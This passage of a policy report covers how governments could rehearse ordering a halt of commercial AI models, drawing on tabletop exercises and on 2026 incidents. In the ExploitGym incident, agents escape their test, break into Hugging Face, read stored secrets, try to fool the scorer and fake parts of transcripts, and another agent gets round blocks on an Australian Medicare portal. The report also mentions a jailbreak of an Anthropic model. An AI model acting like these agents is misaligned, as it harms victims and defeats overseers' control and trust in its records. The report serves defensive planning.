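| 14:02 | All 34 marked "stopped" | 31 have ended, 3 are finishing a command, 6 never received the instruction |
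| 14:06 | Nothing on the list | 6 agents still running |
| 14:15 | Someone logs in to a substation computer with a stolen password | One of the 6 |
| 14:20 | They cut the model server off from the company's network. The logins cease. | The 6 agents' software is still running and keeps asking the model for its next step |
| 14:50 | They reconnect the server for other users. Logins resume. | The 6 agents get their replies and carry on |
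| 15:05 | They find and delete the agents' software and change the stolen passwords | No agents running |

The defenders could have reported success at 14:02, but the agents were not gone until 15:05. The quiet half hour after 14:20 is the most instructive part. Cutting off the model leaves the agents' software running and sending requests to a server it can no longer reach. These failed requests show up in network traffic, but defenders who don't look for them could mistake waiting agents for stopped ones. To confirm the stop, defenders should search the company's computers for the agents' software, check whether the stolen passwords still work, and briefly reconnect the model under watch before calling the halt complete.

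Halting an AI can also do damage. SC Media's *National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise focuses on power sector defense* (2026) describes a range that simulated the power grid and had a physical component. On a range like that, evaluators could see what happens when an agent stops halfway through a switching sequence and leaves a circuit breaker in the wrong position. The defenders' own tools may also use the model to read alerts, in which case a halt would leave them without those tools during an attack. Organisers could measure this effect by giving two teams the same attack and halting the model for only one of them. Ireland's two teams show that one country can field both.

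### What neither format can show

Cyber Storm never touches live systems, and a range is a small copy of a few networks, so neither kind of exercise would show whether a provider can withdraw a commercial model from every machine that runs it. If a developer's representative in Cyber Storm says that the model will be off in ten minutes, exercise control cannot check. The nearest substitute is for the provider to actually withdraw a little-used model version during the exercise while an evaluator sends requests until they fail in every region. A developer might agree to that for a version it already plans to retire.

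Such a test cannot cover open-weight copies outside the range. Evaluators can time how quickly players warn the public about a dangerous model, but they cannot learn how many of the people who downloaded it would delete it.

The agents on a range are also only as capable as the model the organisers were willing to use. If a weak agent stops on command, that is little evidence that a stronger one with a reason to avoid being stopped would do the same. Security rules push organisers towards weaker models, so a range will tend to make the defenders look better than they are. Evaluators should state in the after-action report which model the organisers used and what they allowed it to do.

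Players in both formats also don't face the consequences of a halt. A minister who switches off a model in an exercise gets no lawsuits or complaints from hospitals the next morning, and a chief executive who agrees to it loses no revenue. Planners can script the complaints, but players know they are scripted, so they will probably agree to a halt sooner than they would in a real emergency.

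## AI tabletop exercises already held, and who played in them

Governments and companies have held small discussion exercises about AI emergencies since at least 2024, but none appears to have centered on an order to stop a commercial AI model. In some, officials had to say what they would shut down, and their answers are the best public evidence of how ministers might handle such a decision. Most of these exercises left out the companies that would have to carry out a shutdown.

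### CISA's tabletop of June 2024

In June 2024 CISA held what it called the federal government's "inaugural" tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI took part, along with several smaller firms that sell protection for AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Justice and Defense departments also took part. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the CISA unit that works with companies to plan for cyberattacks, led the session.

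The objectives on CISA's web page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describe the subject as "cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system". This definition is broad, but the session seems to have had a narrower focus. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, called it a chance to "simulate the compromise of a critical AI system", so the AI was probably the target. In most AI halts, an AI system would be doing the damage, and companies would behave differently. A hacked company has good reasons to call CISA, but a company whose own model is attacking an electricity company may want to talk to its lawyers first.

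CISA wanted to find out what information companies and government could share, how companies respond to an incident that unfolds in several stages, and where their plans fell short. All of this matters for a halt, but a halt also needs someone to decide on it, and the objectives don't cover that decision. CISA posted the scenario for the June session on the same page, so other planners can reuse it. In September 2025 the page had no scenario for the follow-up session.

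Scale AI hosted that follow-up, and the players included companies building AI into critical infrastructure. They tested a draft playbook, which CISA then published as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. CISA counted about 150 specialists across both sessions, so the follow-up was probably the larger of the two. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with the reports. It would help officials collect the evidence for a halt, but CISA did not present it as a procedure for ordering one.

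Much of the staff behind this work has since gone. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the number of contractors from one firm at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to ten after a contract expired on 25 July 2025. Contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and helped to maintain relations with other agencies, and the unit had few federal employees. CISA lost about a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It had not replaced its chief AI officer, and other agencies got access to Anthropic's Mythos model before it did. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat information with, which is the problem the playbook was meant to solve.

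CISA's fiscal 2027 budget request would shrink the division that deals with outside partners to 62 posts and close its offices for engagement abroad, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). After Cyber Storm IX, CISA was already unsure which office should be the main contact for foreign governments.

Congress can reject the request, and CISA showed some signs of recovery in the spring. The acting director told staff that it planned to hire more than 300 people, and a draft executive order gave the agency a role in coordinating fixes for software flaws. Some experts had doubted its effectiveness even before the cuts. Anyone writing a halt script in which companies call CISA should still first call the JCDC to check that it is staffed to respond.

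### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND, an American research organisation, ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour discussion that requires no preparation. Players act as the Principals Committee (the cabinet-level members of the National Security Council) and have to recommend a response to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

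In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

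All four groups spent the first turn asking who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If it was China, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. If it was terrorists, players might need a broad coalition that included China.

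The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. One was to isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised. This was the closest the exercise came to an AI halt, and it suggests that officials might accept a narrow halt before they know who is responsible.

A wide halt would be harder to defend on the same grounds. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted a plan to keep developing it while under attack. A halt order is therefore a no-regret step only if it spares the defenders' tools or is brief.

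### What the players would shut down

When the players discussed shutdowns, they most often meant shutting down the machines under attack, such as robots, vehicles and pumps. In all four runs they doubted that the United States could do this on a wide scale, and they asked which machines were riskiest, but nobody had a list. When they tried to work out which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the government's standard list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to guide that choice.

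The players also had practical doubts, since the government would need to know which machines were in use and would need help from their manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players thought the off switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, since attackers who controlled the software could disable a software switch. Two groups worried about security and civil rights if the government required shutdown switches in many connected products. The players expected their emergency measures to do serious economic harm but could not say how much.

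This pessimism applies less directly to a model that a company runs in its own data centres. The agents in the scenario had already spread around the world, and there was no developer to contact. A minister dealing with a hosted model is better placed because a known company can withdraw it, but would face similar questions about which version to stop, who else sells it and which hospitals depend on it.

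Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A forecast of more attacks could therefore do as much to produce a halt as evidence about the attack that already happened. The exercise's planners script that forecast, so they could easily decide the outcome without meaning to.

Two groups discussed what the public should do and still disagreed at the end. Some players suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines, and others answered that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Both groups agreed only that the government would need a clear message. Ideas for striking back at the rogue agents ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably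 compromised the telephone and internet networks, so the government could not rely on those networks for coordination.

By our addition, 50 people took part across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND, other think tanks and universities. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so we can't tell whether the worry about civil rights came from current or former officials. The listed categories don't include company staff, although many players said that most AI talent works in private companies and that the government might need the AI labs' help to analyse a rogue model.

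### RAND's FlowGPT exercises in Europe

RAND Europe used the same two-turn method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in sessions it developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

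This is much closer to the situation in which a government might order a halt, because the model had a known developer and the government could restrict access to it. Some players proposed restricting access, while others preferred to simulate attacks on vital systems to find their weaknesses.

Before they could choose, the officials had to agree on when a growing number of AI-enabled attacks stops being a routine problem for the police and cyber agencies and becomes a national emergency. According to Shamir and colleagues, this debate took time the officials could have spent responding. The American players do not seem to have had the same debate, probably because 26 deaths in one city made the emergency clear. An AI model that helps criminals rob a few more companies each week might never cause a single event that clear. The officials wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds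 in advance.

Acting against FlowGPT was also politically awkward. The government had publicly supported and funded its developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Officials had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on the developer's voluntary risk assessments, which might be biased because the company had a strong interest in keeping the model online. A minister who wanted to avoid admitting a mistake would also have reason to believe those assessments.

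The officials also saw funding and procurement as leverage for getting more information from developers. A government could make its next grant conditional on a tested shutdown procedure and a phone line staffed at night. It would have to set these conditions before a crisis, while the company still wants the money.

In the second turn, another company released an open-weight model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. Shamir and colleagues write that this eliminated the leverage the government had in the first turn. That may be slightly too strong for the first few days, because criminals would still have to find chips to run the new model and adapt their tools to it. A halt could therefore give defenders some time to fix the most exposed systems. But it would do less good each day while continuing to disrupt the hospitals and companies that relied on FlowGPT, so ministers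 who order a halt should also set a date for reviewing it.

The officials had similar trouble wherever they had not prepared. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than general public warnings or silence. A halt notice could likewise tell hospitals which products will stop working and when.

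### The Army's exercise and the AI companies' own planning

The Army's April 2026 exercise included the executives missing from RAND's exercises, but its purpose was to identify existing AI products that could help defend Army networks. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy used AI to attack those networks faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives to suggest products and hoped to try out promising ones within 30 to 90 days. An earlier edition in September 2025, with about 15 chief executives, had led to a project to speed up the Army's use of AI.

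If the Army succeeds, it will join the organisations that a halt would hurt. Its commanders would probably ask for an exemption, and the executives at the Pentagon would have a commercial reason to support them. Planners of a halt exercise should invite someone from Army Cyber Command to make that request in front of the minister.

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of the article, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios but do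 not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning, as Axios describes it, is mainly political. The companies want to brief members of Congress before a disaster to influence the laws that follow it, and they assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly. They may well hold technical drills too, which would probably get less coverage. But if the political work is further along, a government that calls a developer at night could find that the engineers on duty have no plan, even though the lobbyists do.

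### Who was missing

| Exercise | Who played | Who was missing for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | Developers, cloud companies, a chipmaker, security and intelligence officials | Ministers or White House staff; the hospitals and utilities that would lose service |
| Robot Insurgency | Current and former officials, analysts | AI developers, cloud operators, chipmakers, customers |
| FlowGPT | Senior officials from three countries | The same companies, and the platforms that distribute open-weight models |
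| Army, April 2026 | Technology executives, military leaders | Civilian regulators, and anyone with a reason to ask for a stop |
| AI companies' own planning | Executives and company staff | Probably the officials who would order a halt |

CISA came closest to including all the companies that a halt would involve, with at least one developer, two cloud companies and the main maker of AI chips. But its government participants came from security agencies and departments, and no one played a minister who has to choose. RAND had people in that role, and they could only guess what the companies could do. So no exercise with a public record has yet let a minister ask a developer how long it would take to withdraw a model and what else would stop working as a result.

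The platforms that distribute open-weight models are easy to overlook. In FlowGPT's second turn, a platform such as Hugging Face could have taken down the rival model's files and perhaps estimated how many people had already downloaded them. With that estimate, the cabinet would know whether it was dealing with hundreds of copies or hundreds of thousands.

RAND's format has room for 10 to 16 players, so one table could seat these 14: a minister, an adviser, a regulator, a government lawyer, the head of the cyber agency, an Army officer, and one representative each from a developer, two cloud companies, a chipmaker, a model-sharing platform, a hospital, a bank and a grid operator.

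Officials may speak more openly if companies are kept out of some of the discussion. The European officials talked about the embarrassment of acting against a company they had funded, and would probably have said less with its chief executive present. Organisers could hold the first turn with everyone in the room, then ask company staff to leave while the officials decide. The companies would then return to hear the order and say whether they can carry it out.

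### What small discussions can show

A tabletop exercise is good at finding problems that nobody had written down. One player can point out that the telephones might not work, and planners can act on that without knowing how many others would have thought of it.

An exercise run only a few times can easily miss problems. If one group in five would raise a particular problem and RAND runs the exercise four times, the chance that no group raises it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 11 percent. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND runs of a separate scenario about an AI-generated virus, which drew 119 participants.

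Agreement among all four groups is stronger evidence. If only half of all such groups doubted that a wide shutdown was possible, the chance that all four would doubt it is about 6 percent, so most similar groups would probably share the doubt. But RAND chose people who already worked on AI or national security, or who had shown an interest in AI policy, so the result may not hold for other kinds of participants. Finance or health ministers might care less about who the attacker was and more about whether wages would be paid and prescriptions filled.

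France and Germany each had only one FlowGPT session, so any difference between the two groups could be due to national politics or to who attended that day.

The method also shapes the results. RAND's notetakers listen for plans and capabilities that players want, even if players only imply them, so it isn't surprising that every Robot Insurgency group wanted some. The players' fictional staff also presented them with courses of action, and the scenario included the option of shutting down digital systems, so we can't tell how many officials would have thought of a shutdown unprompted. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view, and they want many more runs before judging which policies are best.

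In both RAND series, officials did not want to depend on others to tell them what an AI model was doing. The Americans wanted a rapid way to analyse models, and the Europeans wanted to test them without relying on the developer. Although both series come from one organisation using one method, this is the finding I would trust most, because it came up in different countries and scenarios and the players had little reason to flatter the organisers about it.

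None of these exercises can show how long a halt would take. The Robot Insurgency players had two hours to advise on events a week apart, and nobody had to draft an order, check that it was legal or get a company to confirm it. Running the same scenario with and without a developer's staff would be an inexpensive next step. If the groups that included them decided sooner or chose a narrower halt, planners would have a better reason to insist on inviting them.

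## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a model for the triggering evidence

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency spent their first turn asking who was behind the attack. Hugging Face faced the same question after AI agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI did not work out that the agents were its own until 20 July. Both companies have since published accounts of the incident, so planners of a halt exercise can copy the order in which the facts emerged.

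The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI runs it on closed-off machines with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most a model can do. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part.

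### Who knew what, and when

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | No attack yet | An alert shows agents probing its research network. On-call staff trace them to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | No attack yet | Responders find that a shared software store has an intruder with administrator rights. They rebuild the store, and tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Finds an intruder and cuts off its access by 13 July | Does not know of the attack |
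| 16–17 July | Announces that an AI agent system attacked it, but does not know whose | Learns of the attack and asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | No change | An alert leads staff to agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. They see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Finds that its records match OpenAI's | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

Planners could script the decision of 27 June almost unchanged, when on-call staff correctly traced the alert to a test and let the test continue. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks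 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. At least two people should therefore play the developer, one from the team running the test and one from security, and exercise control should give them different facts.

The attack fell on a weekend, with agents first extracting data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promised that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they previously did not. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. It could tell that agents had carried out the attack, but not whether they ran on a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model.

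Hugging Face also had trouble examining the evidence because the commercial AI models its staff first tried refused to process the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A halt that covered the victim's own analysis model would slow the investigation meant to justify the halt.

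On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. If someone had also asked whether the attacker could be OpenAI, the two companies might have found the answer three days sooner. It came out by accident on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, which Simon Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

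OpenAI's response on 19 July shows the harm a delay of a few hours can do. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which gave OpenAI reason to doubt its own alarms from then on.

### What the August reports added

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the outside account of the intrusion. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent thought and did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of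 these agents had joined the attack.

A minister would want to know how far to trust such records. Agents had faked small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. They had also held administrator rights over machines that stored the messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any way that mattered, but cannot rule it out. There was so much material that they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and those agents made mistakes. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, agreed on the questions and could redact the text, though the investigators say they disclosed any important redactions.

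The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents went looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Neither motive made much sense, because the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers. They held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers.

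The reports came out on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of an AI incident to take weeks or months, and that a narrower initial investigation could establish basic facts sooner. Nobody ordering a halt will have as much evidence as the reports contain, so planners should give the minister roughly what OpenAI had on the evening of 20 July.

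### The Medicare portal: 84 days

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June, 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was researching public spending on medicines and asked for data from a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some requests, the agent got round the blocks and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

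OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox where researchers report security flaws. The agency that runs the portal informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days later, and the news reached the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that weekend.

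| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents | 20 July, 9 days later | 11 August, 54 days later |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 30 days later |
| Total delay | 9 days | 84 days |

Much of the difference probably comes from whether the victim detected the attack. Hugging Face caught its intruder and announced the attack, so OpenAI had something to compare its own records with. Australia's systems failed to detect the breach, and Albanese said that investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A halt procedure that waits for a victim to report an attack would have missed the Australian breach.

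OpenAI chose to wait 30 days between the discovery and the email. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also reports that he promised the company will now notify affected parties immediately. Both cases come from one company in one summer, so they cannot show how long developers usually take.

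Planners can easily rehearse the five days inside the Australian government. The sample inject at the start of this report gives a duty officer 30 minutes to act on a developer's telephone call. Planners could instead send the same message to a public mailbox and time how long it takes to reach that officer.

### Four levels of evidence

Both cases suggest a scale that planners could use to decide what players learn and when. The scale is a proposal, and no government is known to use it.

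| Evidence | Who holds it | How it could be wrong | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An unexplained intrusion | The victim | A human attacker with fast tools, or an attacker using an employee's stolen password | Changing passwords, saving records, and asking AI developers to check their own |
| 2. A trace to an AI company's machines | The victim and the developer, who must compare records | Stolen credentials, traffic relayed through an innocent party, or a test that staff pointed at the wrong target | Stopping the suspect test or account and cutting those machines off from the internet |
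| 3. The developer's confirmation that no person directed it | The developer | An employee or intruder who gave the instructions, or records that agents have faked | Stopping the model everywhere it runs under the same conditions, including inside the company |
| 4. Activity that continues after a stop instruction | The developer, the cloud operator and the victims | An instruction that never arrived, a job that staff restarted, or a person using passwords the agents left behind | Stopping all inference on the model, then cutting the machines' network or power |

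An unexplained intrusion gives little evidence of whether an AI was involved. Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in just under 108 hours. That averages 163 an hour, which an ordinary script can match. Hugging Face also relied on other signs to infer that the attacker was an AI system, such as its use of many short-lived machines. With only this evidence, the government doesn't know which model to halt, but it can send the names of suspect servers and accounts to every large developer and ask for an answer within hours. If someone had done this on 13 or 14 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server.

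A trace can easily lead to the wrong company. The agents worked partly through a program that another organisation ran on Modal, a cloud company, and through somebody else's storage account. Investigators following the connection back from Hugging Face could have stopped at Modal's customer and wrongly accused it. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had matched the passwords, the storage account and the server name. A script should require at least two such matches, one of them from records that the developer does not control.

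A misconfigured test is a different kind of false alarm, because the company's machines really are attacking someone. The misconfiguration is a good reason not to halt the commercial model, but a poor reason to leave the test running, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. An inject could have the developer's duty engineer say, truthfully, "That's just one of our evaluations." A good player would then ask what the agents have reached outside the test.

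Only the developer can confirm that no person directed the agents, because it has the instructions and the transcripts. But it also has an interest in the answer, since a company might prefer to blame a faulty test rather than its model, or its model rather than an employee. The instructions can also be hard to interpret, since many of the agents in July were carrying out tasks that other agents had given them. Wijk and colleagues traced the agents back to their original tasks and found that all or nearly all had started with ExploitGym. On the night, an official could ask the developer for the original instructions of ten attacking agents, picked at random, and the name of the person who launched them.

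Even with this confirmation, OpenAI took some time to stop the model completely. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days later the company stopped all training and inference on the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, nine days after linking the attack to its agents, it found and shut down one more version. A halt order should therefore name derivative versions and require a second check a week later. No minister could have used the AI Kill Switch Act in July, because members of Congress had not yet introduced it.

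The hard decision for a minister would have been whether to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack and was in use by customers at the time. The agents ran it without the filters that block hacking requests, so their behaviour was weak evidence about the version on sale. Requiring OpenAI to show within a day that those filters would have stopped the attack seems more proportionate than withdrawing the product.

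No public account of the Hugging Face attack describes an agent that received a stop instruction and carried on. The closest case is when agents got back onto the internet after the rebuild of 6 July, but those agents were new, and OpenAI had approved their runs. On 19 July, agents on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. To a victim, this would look like one attacker who refused to stop. To distinguish defiance from the arrival of new agents, evaluators need three timestamps for each agent: when the developer sent the instruction, when the agent's software received it, and when the same agent next acted. If exercise control can't supply them, players shouldn't treat the activity as defiance, though they may still have to cut the network if the harm is continuing.

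The evidence could arrive in a different order. In the Medicare case, the government first learned of the event when the developer admitted it twelve weeks later, with no attack under way. In a case like that, the minister would need to know whether the model is still running and what access it has.

### The reading that the system did what the test asked

Some people consider the Hugging Face attack less significant, arguing that the agents hacked because OpenAI gave them a hacking test and switched off the safeguards. Fortune (2026) took roughly this line in late July, suggesting that the models may not have considered the work cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the related point that the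 attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar.

The test pushed the agents towards cheating. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for another way usually had one of these tasks. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in some settings, which may explain why they took orders from each other.

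Still, the agents were going against their instructions, which told them to use one particular flaw and warned that other methods would fail. Wijk and colleagues show agents recognising that the attack was out of scope and joining in anyway. OpenAI itself calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The Medicare breach fits the sceptics' reading even less well, because nobody had given that agent a hacking task. It was looking up spending figures, and when a request was refused, it got around the blocks.

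The sceptics have a stronger argument about how wide a halt should be. If the danger came from the test conditions, stopping the test would be enough. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That supports leaving the commercial product online, although OpenAI ran the measurement itself and already knew what behaviour to look for.

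Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines and replace its passwords regardless of what the agents were trying to do. Two careful investigations could not agree on the motive after six weeks, so a halt procedure that requires officials to establish a motive first will come too late. Exercise control could have a television expert announce that the system was only doing the task it was given. Players should be able to continue without settling the motive, by asking which passwords the agents still hold and whether anyone has checked that the runs have ended.

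## Two halts that took place in 2026

Planners can draw on the Hugging Face attack for the evidence in a halt script, but much less for the halt itself. Two other events in 2026 help with the halt. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for about 18 days. In September OpenAI paused training and much other work on its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions.

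### What the government ordered in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are versions of one underlying model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse such as hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a smaller group of customers.

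Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The main first-hand account, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describes an export-control directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic refers to "national security authorities" without naming a statute or regulation, and writes that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

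US export controls can apply inside the country because the rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". This appears to have been the first time the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

The directive did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. Seven hours is a rough upper limit on how long Anthropic took to disable the models, since its statement gives no time for the last successful request. Customers had no advance notice. Anthropic announced the shutdown and apologised to them in the same statement, and promised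 more details within 24 hours.

### The evidence behind the order

According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the directive reportedly came after Amazon gave the Trump administration a report describing a jailbreak of Mythos 5, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The White House then became concerned about China gaining access.

Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since Fable 5 without its safeguards would be close to Mythos 5. The bigger disagreement is about how serious the problem was. Anthropic writes that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read certain code and fix the flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

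Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. But a tester can easily check its claim by giving the same code to Fable 5 and a competitor's model and comparing the results. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so some officials already knew the model. A script should let the minister request this comparison and get an answer within a few hours.

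The four-level evidence scale proposed in the previous section does not cover this case, because it starts with an intrusion and nobody had reported one. The concern was what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. Planners who want to rehearse a halt on these grounds need a separate track in which the evidence is a test result. The minister should face a higher bar for a wide halt on that track, since there is usually time to check.

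Amazon's role is also worth copying. A cloud company that resells a model can supply evidence against the model's developer and also be one of the firms that must carry out the order. Exercise control could have the cloud company report to the government without telling the developer, then see whether any official calls the developer before signing the order.

### How the models came back

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models and that it would begin restoring access the next day. Willison (2026) reproduces the notice, two short sentences with no reasons or conditions. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that Fable 5 returned on 1 July to the platforms Anthropic controls, including its programming interface and coding tool, Claude Code. Customers who buy through a cloud company may have waited longer.

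The notice is a poor model for a restart order because a hospital reading it could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or the government had changed its mind. The original letter had a related fault, since a developer cannot know what to fix if the government does not explain its objection. The directive also barred foreign employees from the models, and some of them may have worked on the safeguards in question. A scripted order should therefore state the concern, the test that would end the halt, and which staff may keep using the model to repair it.

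Anthropic complied but objected. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier models. Exercise control should have the developer's lawyer put this argument to the minister.

### Little evidence of disruption

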